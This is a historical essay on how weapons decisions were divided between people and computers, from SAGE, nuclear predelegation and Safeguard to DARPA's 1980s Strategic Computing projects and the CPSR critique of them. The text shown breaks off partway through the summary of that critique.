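# Human control in Cold War military AI: what the programmes of the 1980s promised and how later rules on autonomous weapons compare

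## How people and computers shared weapons decisions before 1983

A human in the loop is a person whose approval a weapon system needs before it can fire at a particular target. This is one way to divide decisions between people and computers in war, a problem that became practical in the 1950s, when the United States built a computer network to direct its air defences. In the 1980s the US government paid for much more ambitious military AI and missile-defence programmes. One was Strategic Computing, whose plan was published in 1983 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research-funding agency. The planners gave some decisions to machines and others to people. Governments face the same choice today in their talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one.

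### The steps of an engagement

Armed forces call an attack on a target an engagement. They divide it into steps in various ways, but six steps cover the whole process: detect, identify, select, authorize, fire and assess. When a missile battery guards an airfield, for example, its radar detects an aircraft, and the crew or the computer identifies it as friendly, neutral or hostile. If several hostile aircraft are coming, the crew or the computer selects which one to shoot at and with which missile. Someone authorizes the shot, the battery fires, and the crew or the computer assesses whether the missile hit and whether to shoot again. A person or a machine can perform almost any of these steps, so calling a weapon "automatic" means little without specifying which steps are automatic.

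Suppose a missile battery's computer has selected a target and has a missile ready. With a human in the loop, the computer displays the target and does not fire unless the officer on duty orders it to. With a human on the loop, the computer fires by itself unless the officer, who is watching, stops it, for example by pressing a button during a 20-second countdown. With the human out of the loop, the officer switched the battery on earlier, and it has since been selecting and attacking whatever meets its criteria, with no person able to intervene in time.

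The last two arrangements differ only in how much time a person has to intervene. If the countdown is cut from 20 seconds to one, the stop button is still on the console, but nobody can press it in time. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, therefore classes a sentry gun as out of the loop even though its commander can switch it off. It treats the US Navy's Phalanx gun the same way, because a person monitors and reacts much more slowly than the machine. Usage is not settled, however. The same entry gives as an example of "on the loop" a rifle that times its own shot, but only at a target a person has selected. Under the definitions above, that rifle is much closer to having a human in the loop. Anyone who reads that a weapon keeps a person "on the loop" therefore has to find out what the person does.

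### Permission in advance

Preauthorization is permission to fire given in advance, sometimes long before the shot, for a class of situations rather than a particular target. Its most consequential early use was with nuclear weapons.

In the mid-1950s the US military was preparing to shoot at Soviet bombers with nuclear rockets and missiles, whose large blast would make up for poor aim. Any use of a nuclear weapon then required the president's explicit permission. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of MIT, advised in February 1955 that there might be no time to get permission in the short, hectic period after radar detected a raid. In April 1956 President Eisenhower signed an authorization that let officers use nuclear air-defence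 weapons in certain emergencies without asking again. General Earle Partridge, who ran continental air defence, told a magazine the next year that the president had approved the use of "any weapon at our disposal if there is a hostile aircraft in the system". He said he would not have to wire Washington first, though he would probably be on the telephone to people when the weapon went off.

Eisenhower later extended the practice beyond air defence. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of instructions for senior commanders to late 1959. A 1959 memo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, limited the authority to cases where urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president" or by someone empowered to act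 for him. The instructions to the Atlantic commander, which survive with heavy deletions in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, also forbade him to assume that the United States had been attacked until he had tried every available means of communication and failed.

Eisenhower's 1956 order gave authorization months or years before any bomber appeared. The officers on duty still had to identify aircraft, and the decision depended almost entirely on how they applied the word "hostile".

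A mine separates the human decision from the attack even further, because no officer makes the final decision to fire. The crew that lays a naval mine chooses its location and type of trigger, but the ship that sets it off may arrive months later and may be one the crew would never have chosen to sink. With a homing torpedo, the gap is only minutes. A submarine captain picks a target and fires, and the torpedo then steers towards the sound its sensors pick up, which may come from another ship. Navies used both weapons in the Second World War, so the gap between decision and attack is older than military computing and does not depend on the weapon having any intelligence.

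Since the loop vocabulary says little about cases like these, four plainer questions are more useful when reading the documents of any weapons programme:

1. Who selects the target?
2. Who authorizes fire?
3. When does that person give the authorization?
4. What can the person see, and what can they refuse?

The last question helps identify arrangements that give people less control in practice than on paper. An officer who sees a symbol marked "hostile" and has ten seconds to press a button can approve or decline, but has no other information to check the symbol against.

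### SAGE and the steps its operators kept

The US Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network, in the 1950s with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), people had until then detected, evaluated and intercepted aircraft without computers, but faster aircraft and advances in missiles had made that manual system inadequate. SAGE divided the country into sectors, each with a "direction center" in a concrete blockhouse. Radars sent data there over telephone lines, and a computer with almost 60,000 vacuum tubes turned the data into a moving picture of the sky. More than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen worked from that picture, most of them at consoles wired to the computer. The Air Force planned 46 centres in 1955 and built 22, according to *The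 Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019). The last six ran until 1983.

An Air Force film of the period follows one imaginary raid through a centre. Earnest, Wong and Edwards (1998), in *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*, a public lecture by two SAGE veterans and a historian, began with a showing of it. Together with IBM's manual it gives roughly this division of work:

| Step | Computer | People |
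|---|---|---|
| Detect | Turns radar returns into tracks on a screen | Monitor the tracks and pass on unidentified ones |
| Identify | Compares tracks with filed flight plans | Judge whether an unidentified track is hostile |
| Select | Displays the threat and the weapons available | Size up the threat and choose a response |
| Authorize | None | A weapons director commits the interceptors |
| Fire | Guides the fighters towards the target | The pilot locks on and fires |
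| Assess | Counts weapons committed; guides aircraft home | Decide whether to commit more |

With a piloted fighter, the last person in the chain was the pilot, near the target. SAGE also controlled the Bomarc, a pilotless missile, for which the final human act was a command from a console many miles away. When a member of the 1998 audience asked whether the system could launch without human intervention, Les Earnest, an engineer who had helped bring Bomarc under SAGE control, said it could not. He explained that a weapons director had to designate the target and hand it to an intercept director, who launched the missile. The historian Paul Edwards added that SAGE's designers had considered automatic launch.

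In the backup network that followed SAGE, the human role in firing a weapon was small but real. *AN/GSA-51 Radar Course Directing Group for the Back Up Interceptor Control System*, a fact sheet from the manufacturer, Burroughs Corporation, describes how the operator paired a weapon with a track and committed it. The computer then checked that the interception was possible and sent the pre-launch and fire commands itself. This still counts as having a human in the loop because the operator authorized the weapon's use, even though the firing was automatic.

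*Sage*, a description of the system by its designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, presents the filtering of information as one of its chief merits. The computer summarized the picture differently for each console and could force urgent displays onto an operator's screen. Operators could refuse the computer, but it could also reject their actions, and a second, smaller screen could tell them why. The picture depended on radars that an enemy could jam. Earnest recalled asking a colleague in his first week what they did when the radars were jammed, and hearing that they shut down. He and Edwards both thought that SAGE would have failed in a real war. The mass bomber raid never came, so nobody knows how well SAGE's division of labour between people and computers would have worked under attack.

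### Why the operators kept them

A sentence such as "the operator commits the weapon" can mean three different things. It may state a binding requirement, in which case an order, a law or a safety rule forbids firing without that person, and somebody has to answer for a breach. It may only describe how the designers expect the crew to work, and a later software change could make that description out of date without anyone breaking a rule. Or it may reflect a limit of the technology, in which case the reason for having the person there lasts only until a machine can do the job.

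SAGE's designers justified its human operators mostly on grounds of competence. Everett and colleagues wrote that many tasks "are better performed by the man", who could recognize certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than "any of our present computers". They held that operators were "required" for tactical judgments such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. In context, "required" refers to competence. They cited no rule that reserved these judgments to people, and by writing "present" they left open whether better computers could make them.

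The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider wrote more bluntly in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that in many large computer-centred control systems, the human operators mainly handled functions that had proved infeasible to automate. He called these "semi-automatic" systems, which had been meant to be fully automatic but "fell short of the goal". He did not name SAGE in that passage, but he almost certainly had it in mind, since "semi-automatic" is part of its name, and Edwards's remark about automatic launch fits his reading. Licklider wanted a partnership in which people set goals and judged results while computers did the routine work. He expected this partnership to be temporary, and conceded that machines might eventually outdo the human brain in most of its functions. His view was influential because in October 1962 he became the first head of DARPA's computer research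 programme, according to *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of recollections.

Nuclear warheads brought a binding requirement for human control. To get Bomarc certified to carry one, the team Earnest led had to prove that no one person could launch the missile; he said it would take "at least two berserk people". The team also had to show that an accidental launch was extremely unlikely, which proved difficult. Each launch site had two telephone lines to the computer. If both failed, a switching box amplified the line noise into a random stream of bits, and the engineers calculated that this stream would contain a firing command after a little over two minutes. The missile also needed a valid direction, speed and altitude within a set time, so it would probably rise into launch position and then abort. By Earnest's account, one did this near Washington two weeks after the team reported the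 problem. An earlier review had found a worse fault. If a crew ran a launch test and then turned the switch from "test" to "operate" without resetting each missile, all of them would fire. These are one engineer's memories, four decades on, but they illustrate that a rule about who may launch works only to the extent that the wiring enforces it, a point that rules on human control often leave out.

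### Missiles and the shrinking of the decision

SAGE's designers built it to defend against bombers. A bomber flying at 600 miles an hour takes half an hour to cover 300 miles, long enough for several officers to confer. An intercontinental missile's warhead, falling at roughly four miles a second, covers the same distance in about 75 seconds. Licklider warned in 1960 that a commander could not safely count on more than ten minutes for a critical decision. Missile defence allowed far less time.

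Safeguard, then the only American defence against ballistic missiles, became fully operational on 28 September 1975, according to Lang (2017) in *SMDC History*. Its short-range interceptor, the Sprint, was meant to catch warheads inside the atmosphere. In a December 1970 test described in the U.S. Army's *SMDC history if at first you dont succeed*, a Sprint reached its assigned point in space about 10 seconds after launch. That was too fast for a chain of directors to pass a target from console to console, and Safeguard had no such chain. According to *Data Processing System*, a chapter from a technical account of Safeguard, its computers identified and tracked the threat, allocated interceptors, calculated where to meet the warheads and generated the launch orders. The tasks left to people were releasing the nuclear weapons, monitoring the automatic operation and taking manual control if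 required.

Once the president had given authority, officers in the command post at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado entered a coded message that released the stockpile of interceptors for use. The commander at the console could then order "Hold Fire" or "Cease Engage" against an individual target, or force an interception, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense Center*, a companion chapter.

Safeguard differed from SAGE on almost every one of the four questions. The computer selected the target. The president authorized fire once, for the whole stock of missiles, before the system had assigned any of them to a warhead. The commander could refuse a particular shot if he noticed it and acted in time. In the terms used above, Safeguard combined preauthorization with a human on the loop. The commander's veto may have given him some real control over the long-range Spartan interceptor. For a Sprint,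 with the consoles in Colorado and the missiles in North Dakota, it is hard to see how he could have weighed a single target before the engagement was over.

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) predicted that the success of military AI would push people from deciding to supervising, and finally to minding a kill switch. Safeguard had moved people from deciding to supervising more than forty years earlier, without AI or any record of success in combat, because time was so short. The paper also describes a later answer to the shortage of time, in the US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system. Officers and senior crew use their judgment to prepare packages of automatic behaviour before a deployment, well before any target appears, and the captain activates them when needed.

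### Expert systems

Safeguard's computers were fast at calculations that engineers could specify completely, such as the path of a falling warhead. Judging the intent of an ambiguous aircraft, or which of several plans a commander should prefer, is a different kind of problem. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By then, researchers had a technique that seemed to let machines do such thinking, and the programmes of the 1980s relied on it heavily.

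An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules collected from human specialists to reach conclusions or recommendations. Its builders interview the specialists and write down what they know as separate rules. A second part of the program, the inference engine, compares the rules with the facts of the case. Whenever the "if" part of a rule is true, the engine adds the "then" part to its list of facts and looks through the rules again. For the battery at the airfield, three rules might read:

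1. If an aircraft does not answer the identification signal and matches no flight plan, then it is unidentified.
2. If an unidentified aircraft is flying towards the airfield at more than 400 miles an hour, then it is hostile.
3. If a hostile aircraft is within 30 miles, then recommend firing a missile.

An aircraft might be silent, absent from the flight plans, and approaching at 450 miles an hour from 25 miles away. Rule 1 would classify it as unidentified, rule 2 would use that result to classify it as hostile, and rule 3 would then recommend a missile. The method was attractive because specialists could add a rule without rewriting the rest of the program, and an officer who asked for the reason could get the list of rules that had led to the advice.

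If the aircraft is instead an airliner with a broken radio transponder that has left its route to avoid a storm, every rule still applies, and the program still recommends shooting it down. An officer who knew about the storm might telephone air traffic control. The program has no rule about storms and cannot detect that one is missing. Its builders can add one later, but they can write rules only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. Licklider had assigned such cases to people because, he argued, each is very improbable but together they are often far too likely to neglect.

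Rule 3 ends in a recommendation, so the officer still decides whether to act on it. An engineer could remove the officer from the decision without changing any of the three rules by connecting Rule 3's output to the launch circuit instead of the screen.

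## 1984 to 1993: What DARPA's three projects built

DARPA chose one application of Strategic Computing, the AI programme it had begun in 1983, for each of the three large armed services. The Army was to get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a battle management system to track threats, compare responses, assign weapons and monitor results. Contractors began work in 1984. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in 1988, and the pilot's assistant stalled in the early 1990s without reaching a cockpit. The Navy was using part of its software routinely by 1987, mostly to keep track of its own ships.

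### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) in August 1984. The contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding. The company put a fibreglass shell the size of a small truck on an eight-wheeled chassis and filled it with computers, an air conditioner and a diesel engine. A single video camera at the front faced forward. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first planned one, so the engineers had about nine months to make the vehicle follow a road.

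Their own account, *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985), describes four stages:

1. **Camera.** The camera took a colour picture of the road ahead, and a computer digitized its red, green and blue parts.
2. **Road edges.** The software combined the three colours so that the road stood out from its surroundings. It blurred the result to hide the texture of the surface, then used a brightness threshold to sort the pixels into road and not-road. The boundary between the two gave the edges.
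3. **Path.** From the edges and the angle of the camera, the software calculated a line of points along the middle of the road, each with a confidence score. A second program fitted a smooth curve through the points, joined it to the previous curve and divided it into pieces 25 centimetres long.
4. **Steering.** A third program drove the vehicle along these pieces in turn. Twenty-five times a second it compared the vehicle's position and heading with the current piece, and corrected the steering and speed.

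The second and third stages were the slowest. The engineers set the software to produce a new description of the road every 2.4 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at the planned 5 km/h would travel more than three metres. The vehicle therefore always steered by a curve computed from an older picture, and the engineers had to work out how old that picture could safely be.

They estimated the steering error *E*, in metres, after the vehicle had followed one curve for a distance *D*:

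*E* = 0.3 + 0.02*D*

The 0.3 covered fixed errors in the controls. The 0.02 combined three errors that grew with distance: camera misalignment (0.01), mistakes in locating the road edges (0.008) and drift in the navigation system (0.002). The road was six metres wide and the vehicle three, which left 1.5 metres on either side, but for safety the engineers allowed an error of only 0.5 metres. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a *D* of 10 metres. The vehicle needed one processing period to finish a curve and another to prepare the next, so it could travel no more than 10 metres in two periods. At 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres a second, each period could last at most 3.6 seconds. At the 20 km/h planned for 1986, the limit would have been 0.9 seconds.

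If the software assigned low confidence to what it had found, the vehicle steered by a surveyed map of the track instead. The rules of the demonstration allowed this for up to a quarter of the distance.

On the day, the ALV covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of those metres under visual control. The Army paper *Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) gave its speed as 5 km/h, but the time and distance work out at about 3.5 km/h. The vehicle produced 238 descriptions of the road, or one every 4.5 seconds. Under the engineers' formula, that rate was too slow for 5 km/h but just fast enough for 3.5 km/h.

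The published milestones for later years vary between Leighty and Lane's list and Martin Marietta's. The table gives both figures where they differ.

| Date | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km of road at 5 km/h, at least 75% by vision | 1,016 m at about 3.5 km/h, 86% by vision |
| November 1985 | 2 or 5 km of road at up to 10 km/h | Passed a test with a sharp curve and a junction, though often behaving erratically |
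| 1986 | 5 or 20 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Good road-following in June; work on obstacles began only that summer |
| 1987 | 5 or 10 km across open country at up to 5 km/h | Drove across country on a route it had planned itself (summer); averaged 14 km/h on road, and passed plastic rubbish bins at up to 8 km/h (November) |
| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h | DARPA cancelled the project in April |
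| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of road at up to 50 km/h | None |

On the cross-country run, the ALV used a digital map and its sensors to find its way around gullies, bushes and steep slopes, with planning software from a team at Hughes, another contractor. Roland and Shiman call it the first time an autonomous vehicle had done this. But the ALV was about a year behind schedule in avoiding obstacles on a road, and the plan's hardest tasks were still to come.

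Most of the trouble was in the vision software, whose performance varied from month to month and even from test to test. Dirt that other vehicles had tracked onto the tarmac caused errors, as did repair patches, tree shadows, and the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the surface. The University of Maryland wrote one road-following program after another. The first failed outside the laboratory, the second assumed that the ground was flat, and the third handled hills but not curves. A fourth handled both, but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

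DARPA's schedule made this harder to fix. The agency had started the vehicle at the same time as the research meant to supply it, and several universities and companies were still waiting for their vision contracts when the ALV made its first run. Martin Marietta's engineers then faced a public demonstration or formal review every few months. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of these events, and had little time to try risky software from the universities. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told a review panel in November 1987 that the project was "too much demo-driven". By then, his university had built a cheaper robot van, the Navlab, for slow experiments away from the press. The Navlab's researchers kept improving it for years, and in 1991 they still held that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road.

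People had two roles in controlling the ALV. According to Leighty and Lane, an operator would give the vehicle its mission and any constraints. The vehicle would then plan a route, drive it, and go around obstacles or replan as needed, asking the operator for help if it found no acceptable route. During the road tests, a test conductor also held a deadman switch that could halt the vehicle. The conductor was therefore "on the loop" for driving, though the term applies only by analogy because the ALV carried no weapon.

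The sources disagree on whether the Army ever wanted the vehicle. Leighty and Lane wrote that Army users were "very interested" in robots and had already listed 14 variants, from mine detectors to anti-tank weapons. The two men had reason to report enthusiasm, since they worked for the Army laboratory that managed the ALV contract and for the Army's tank command, which planned to build on the results. Roland and Shiman found that the Army showed little interest and had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles. An essay from the Good Science Project, which draws partly on their book, adds that the Army did not commit money to the early work. One officer complained that the ALV was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. The complaint missed the point of a research vehicle, but it shows how little DARPA had done to explain the project.

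These accounts can be reconciled. The Army's schools wanted a vehicle that a soldier could soon drive by remote control, and they could have that without the ALV. So DARPA was paying alone for a project whose first phase had cost over $13 million. After the November 1987 review, it dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a shared test bed, at $3–4 million a year, but few took up the offer. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Clinton Kelly, its main sponsor at the agency, had left. When DARPA returned to self-driving ground vehicles in the early 1990s, it ran and paid for the work jointly with the Army.

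### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force welcomed its project from the start, and its laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, did most of the planning and supervised the work. In February 1986 DARPA and the Air Force chose two teams of contractors, one under Lockheed ($13.2 million) and one under McDonnell Aircraft ($8.8 million). Both companies paid half the cost themselves because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the next fighter.

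The Pilot's Associate was a group of expert systems, the rule-based programs described earlier, that shared information and divided the work of a second crew member. Banks and Lizza (1991), in *Pilot's Associate*, describe two "assessors", two planners and an interface. Sheila Banks was the project's chief engineer at the Air Force laboratory and Carl Lizza managed it there. The five parts had these jobs:

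- The situation assessor worked out what was around the aircraft and what threatened it.
- The system status assessor watched the aircraft's own equipment for faults.
- The mission planner prepared the route and revised it when circumstances changed.
- The tactics planner proposed responses to immediate threats.
- The pilot interface handled communication in both directions between the pilot and the other four.

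The designers soon found that the pilot sometimes got conflicting advice because each program had its own objective, a problem that a single expert system does not have. For example, a tactics planner might recommend a hard turn that used a lot of fuel, while the mission planner recommended saving fuel for the flight home. To choose between them, the system needed information about what the pilot was trying to do, which a pilot in combat has no time to type in.

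Lockheed used a "plan and goal graph", a diagram stored in the computer that links each goal a pilot might have to the plans that would achieve it, and each plan to the actions it requires. The software can follow these links down from a goal to find how to reach it, or up from the pilot's actions to infer the goal. A descent, for example, could belong to a plan for landing or a plan for hiding from radar. If the pilot is also approaching a known missile site and has not lowered the wheels, only the second plan fits. The system can then stop giving advice about runways and look for low ground.

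An invented example shows how the parts would fit together. A fighter is on its way to a target when its warning receiver picks up a radar ahead:

1. The situation assessor matches the signal to a type of anti-aircraft missile and calculates that the planned route passes within its range.
2. The status assessor reports that the aircraft's jammer has failed and that it has fuel for a short detour.
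3. The mission planner works out a detour that adds four minutes. The tactics planner proposes staying on course but flying low behind a ridge.
4. The pilot has kept the nose pointed at the target and increased speed. From the graph, the software infers that the pilot still means to attack on time, so the interface shows the low route first and the detour second.
5. The pilot takes one of the two routes, or ignores both and turns for home. In the last case the software infers a new goal and starts planning the return.

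The pilot authorizes the choice by flying the aircraft, and can refuse anything. But the programs have already identified the threat, discarded other options and ranked the remaining two. If the assessor has misidentified a friendly radar as hostile, the pilot sees two ways to avoid a danger that does not exist. Such an assistant leaves the decision to a person but heavily influences it. The more accurately it infers what the pilot wants, the less reason the pilot has to look for a third option.

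Lockheed gave its first major demonstration in March 1988, in a cockpit simulation. The Good Science Project essay reports that the system handled a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan as the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and deployed flares to decoy heat-seeking missiles. The computers needed 180 minutes to work through 30 minutes of flight. The planners did not consider this behind schedule, because they expected much faster machines by about 1990. At that speed, the demonstration tested the quality of the advice but not how a pilot would respond to it with only seconds to decide.

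Releasing flares was the only action on that list; the rest of the defence against the missile was advice. If the software released them without a new order, somebody must have decided beforehand that it could. That would be a mild form of preauthorization, since releasing a flare by mistake wastes it but kills nobody. The order to attack, however, would come from the pilot. The planners wanted the pilot to be able to speak to the system, using a vocabulary small enough to work in a noisy cockpit, and the essay's example of a command is "Fire!".

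A second demonstration in November 1989 added reasoning from imperfect sensor data, and the Air Force moved on to a version meant for real flight. The project stalled at that stage. The software could not reliably recognize certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict where they would lead. In their 1991 paper, Banks and Lizza wrote that the programme "often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They listed weak methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling the pilot, and a lack of techniques for checking that a large expert system was correct. The lack of checking techniques matters most for human control, because an air force that cannot check a program's rules has a good reason to keep a pilot between the program and the weapons, whatever its view of human control in principle.

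*A UAV Pilot's Associate* (2009), an engineering paper, says the programme ended in 1992 and describes its output as recommendations to the pilot. The Army later applied the idea to helicopters by sponsoring a Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, under a five-year contract that *User acceptance of an intelligent user interface* puts at $80 million.

### Battle management for the Navy and the Army

DARPA and the Navy split the battle management project into two systems, one for the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor and the other for an aircraft carrier.

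The headquarters system was to consist of five expert systems, each for a different part of the staff's work. Roland and Shiman describe them as follows:

| System | Job |
|---|---|
| FRESH (Force Requirements Expert System) | Monitor the readiness of ships and help assign them to tasks |
| CASES (Capabilities Assessment Expert System) | Compare the strength of US and hostile forces |
| CAMPSIM | Simulate the outcome of different courses of action |
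| OPGEN | Develop operational plans for a given strategy |
| STRATUS | Help plan strategy for a whole theatre of war |

FRESH came first. It was built for a job that takes up a lot of a fleet headquarters' time. If a destroyer reports a broken engine, for example, the staff has to work out which of its assignments will suffer, which other ships have the right equipment and crew, how far away they are, and what will go undone if one of them moves. The problem suited an expert system well because the information was already in the headquarters' records and experienced officers knew the rules for using it.

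The developers set up a test bed in a room near the operations centre at Pearl Harbor in 1985 and 1986. It received the same data as the headquarters, but they isolated it so that it could not accidentally affect real operations. Naval officers used each version and said what was wrong with it. The first prototype of FRESH arrived in June 1986, and two months later the team demonstrated it with a program that let officers type questions in ordinary naval English, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 words. By 1987 FRESH did in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours, and the Navy used it routinely to monitor the readiness of its Pacific ships. Work on CASES did not begin until August 1987, nearly a year late, and the developers left the other three systems until 1988.

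Carnegie Mellon designed the carrier system, called the Combat Action Team, to monitor possible threats to a group of ships, warn of them and recommend countermeasures. The Navy installed a version on the carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986, found it useful in exercises that May, and sent an improved version on a six-month voyage to the western Pacific later that year. The system could not yet run in real time, so it would have been of little use against an incoming attack even if connected to the ship's missiles.

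Most of the facts about threats were classified, and the Carnegie Mellon researchers neither had security clearances nor wanted them. They wrote the software using made-up data and gave it to a Navy laboratory, which added the real information and removed it again before returning the software for improvement. The researchers therefore never saw the knowledge on which their program based its warnings, and the officers who saw the warnings had not written the program, so anyone who doubted a warning would have needed both groups to trace it.

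The Army's counterpart, AirLand Battle Management, joined Strategic Computing a little later and took its name from the Army's doctrine for fighting in Europe. The Army agreed in 1985 to share the cost, and contractors started work the next year. Two programs were to help corps and division staffs plan troop movements, and a third was to plan the corps' artillery support. DARPA wanted the finished system to cut the time a corps staff needed for a battle plan from three days to two hours. Roland and Shiman do not report that the Army reached this target, but they do record enthusiastic reviews of an early prototype, ANALYST, which an infantry division tried out at Fort Lewis in Washington State.

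None of these systems released a weapon. FRESH recommended ships, CASES compared forces, and the Army's programs drafted plans that a commander could change or discard. Most of them were used before an engagement began, when a staff decides which forces will be where. The carrier system also identified threats and suggested responses, and the Army's artillery program must have come close to selecting targets, since a fire-support plan specifies what the guns will shoot at. In both cases, officers still authorized and carried out the firing through the same orders as before.

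A computer's advice can still narrow a commander's choice. A staff that spends three days on a plan argues about it and learns why it rejected the alternatives. If a computer produced the plan in two hours, the staff could use the time saved to examine it or simply to attack sooner. DARPA's target covered only the speed of planning, so it did not distinguish between these uses.

The programme's clearest success in wartime was also a planning aid. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, US military planners used DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, to schedule the movement of troops, vehicles and supplies. A large deployment plan lists thousands of items, each with a place and a date, and changing one can disrupt many others. DART let planners edit the list and quickly test whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. The planners still decided what to send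 first and what to leave behind when transport ran short, and DART had no part in choosing targets.

### Did people keep authority by design?

In all three projects, then, people kept the most important decisions. One way to find out why is to ask whether people would still have been making those decisions if each project had met all its goals.

The Pilot's Associate and the battle management systems would have left people in control even if they had worked perfectly. A perfect Pilot's Associate would still have been advising a pilot. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987), a technical paper from early in the project, says the system was meant to improve the pilot's awareness of the situation by helping with "information management and aircraft control". The Air Force took the same view of automation in general. *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in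 January 1984, reports that the service was automating its aircraft to a very high degree while showing that this would "enhance – not diminish" the pilot's role. The Air Force was run largely by pilots and had obvious reasons to say so, but its interest in keeping pilots also made the commitment more believable.

FRESH is better evidence because it worked. There is no sign that officers handed over any authority once the software could do 15 hours' work in 90 minutes, as one would expect if they had kept it only because the software was poor. The Navy had set the requirements itself and had asked for help with staff work. The limits of the technology probably explain FRESH's narrow scope, since the Navy may have asked only for what expert systems looked able to deliver. They do not explain why a tool for assigning ships gave its results to an officer when sending orders directly to the ships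 would have been technically easy.

The land vehicle's designers, by contrast, wanted to remove the driver, and people stayed involved only where the software failed. Leighty and Lane planned to use remote control across open country and for harder manoeuvres "now requiring man in the control loop". With the word "now", they justified the human role only by the state of the technology, as the SAGE designers did with "present" in their remark about what computers could do. Leighty and Lane's schedule for the following years gradually reduced each driver's work until one driver and one commander could run a whole platoon of robots.

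The same paper applies this reasoning to weapons. The Army's Infantry School wanted a robot that could destroy tanks. In the first version, an infantryman with a control box would guide the robot into position, find the target, aim, fire and steer the missile, so a human would be in the loop at almost every step. Eventually, the school wanted to add "autonomous mobility and automatic target detection and servicing". "Servicing" a target is military jargon for attacking it. The paper does not say whether a soldier would still have approved each shot, but it does give a practical reason for not requiring approval. It calls communications the "weak link" of any robot under human supervision. If an enemy jammed the radio, a robot that needed the operator's approval could no longer fire.

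Civilian planners of the time were sometimes more explicit about phasing out human approval. The Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986) records an October 1985 workshop at which DARPA's manager for the Pilot's Associate spoke. At the same workshop, Paul Neumann of the Federal Aviation Administration set out his agency's plans in phases. In the second phase, controllers would have to approve the computer's advice. In the third, that requirement would end, and the computer would send clearances to pilots "without controller intervention".

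DARPA published no such timetable for weapons, but in the summer of 1986 it added a project called "smart weapons" to Strategic Computing and gave contracts to seven teams led by large defence companies. Roland and Shiman describe an unmanned aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory and launch bombs at a target, and a smart bomb that would help find its own target. Both needed a computer about the size of a soup can, far smaller than anything on the ALV. They were meant to locate and attack targets far behind enemy lines, where a person could hardly have supervised each shot.

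Strategic Computing had no general rule that people must select targets or approve each attack. If it had, DARPA could not have started that project. The pilots and naval staffs kept their authority because their services had asked for assistants. When a service asked for a machine that could fight alone, DARPA was willing to pay for the research. The main obstacle was that computers could not yet recognize what their cameras recorded. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that obstacle would last. He believed AI was possible in theory but computers were too slow and the basic ideas too weak, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. By 1989 he had cut the budget for AI and robotics from $47 million to less than $31 million and shifted the office's focus to faster computers.

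## 1984 to 1990: Computer scientists dispute whether human control would last

In December 1984, before any of DARPA's three projects had produced a working system, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published a critique of the plan behind them. They argued that the plan would lead the armed forces to rely on computers for decisions that neither computers nor people could make reliably.

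The three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 as a mailing list about nuclear war at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Ornstein, its chairman, had worked on SAGE early in his career. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes a debate among members over whether to oppose military computing as immoral or as unworkable. Smith, the first president, favoured the technical argument, and the group mostly followed him. This gave CPSR credibility, because its members were questioning the technology they worked on for a living. But an objection based on what computers could not do would fail if computers became able to do it, so Ornstein and his colleagues claimed that they never would.

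### The case against the plan

They made their case first in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and two months later in *Communications of the ACM*, a journal for computer scientists. The magazine Computers and People reprinted the second version in 1985. Jonathan Tucker (1985), in *The Strategic Computer Initiative*, quoted the first. Taken together, the two versions have five steps:

1. War is becoming too fast for people to manage unaided. Weapons are also more powerful, and more time and distance separate planning from execution, so a miscalculation can do enormous damage before anyone corrects it. Commanders respond by giving computers more of the work.
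2. Computers respond badly to situations that their programmers did not foresee. DARPA's planners agreed, and gave this as a reason for developing a new kind of computer.
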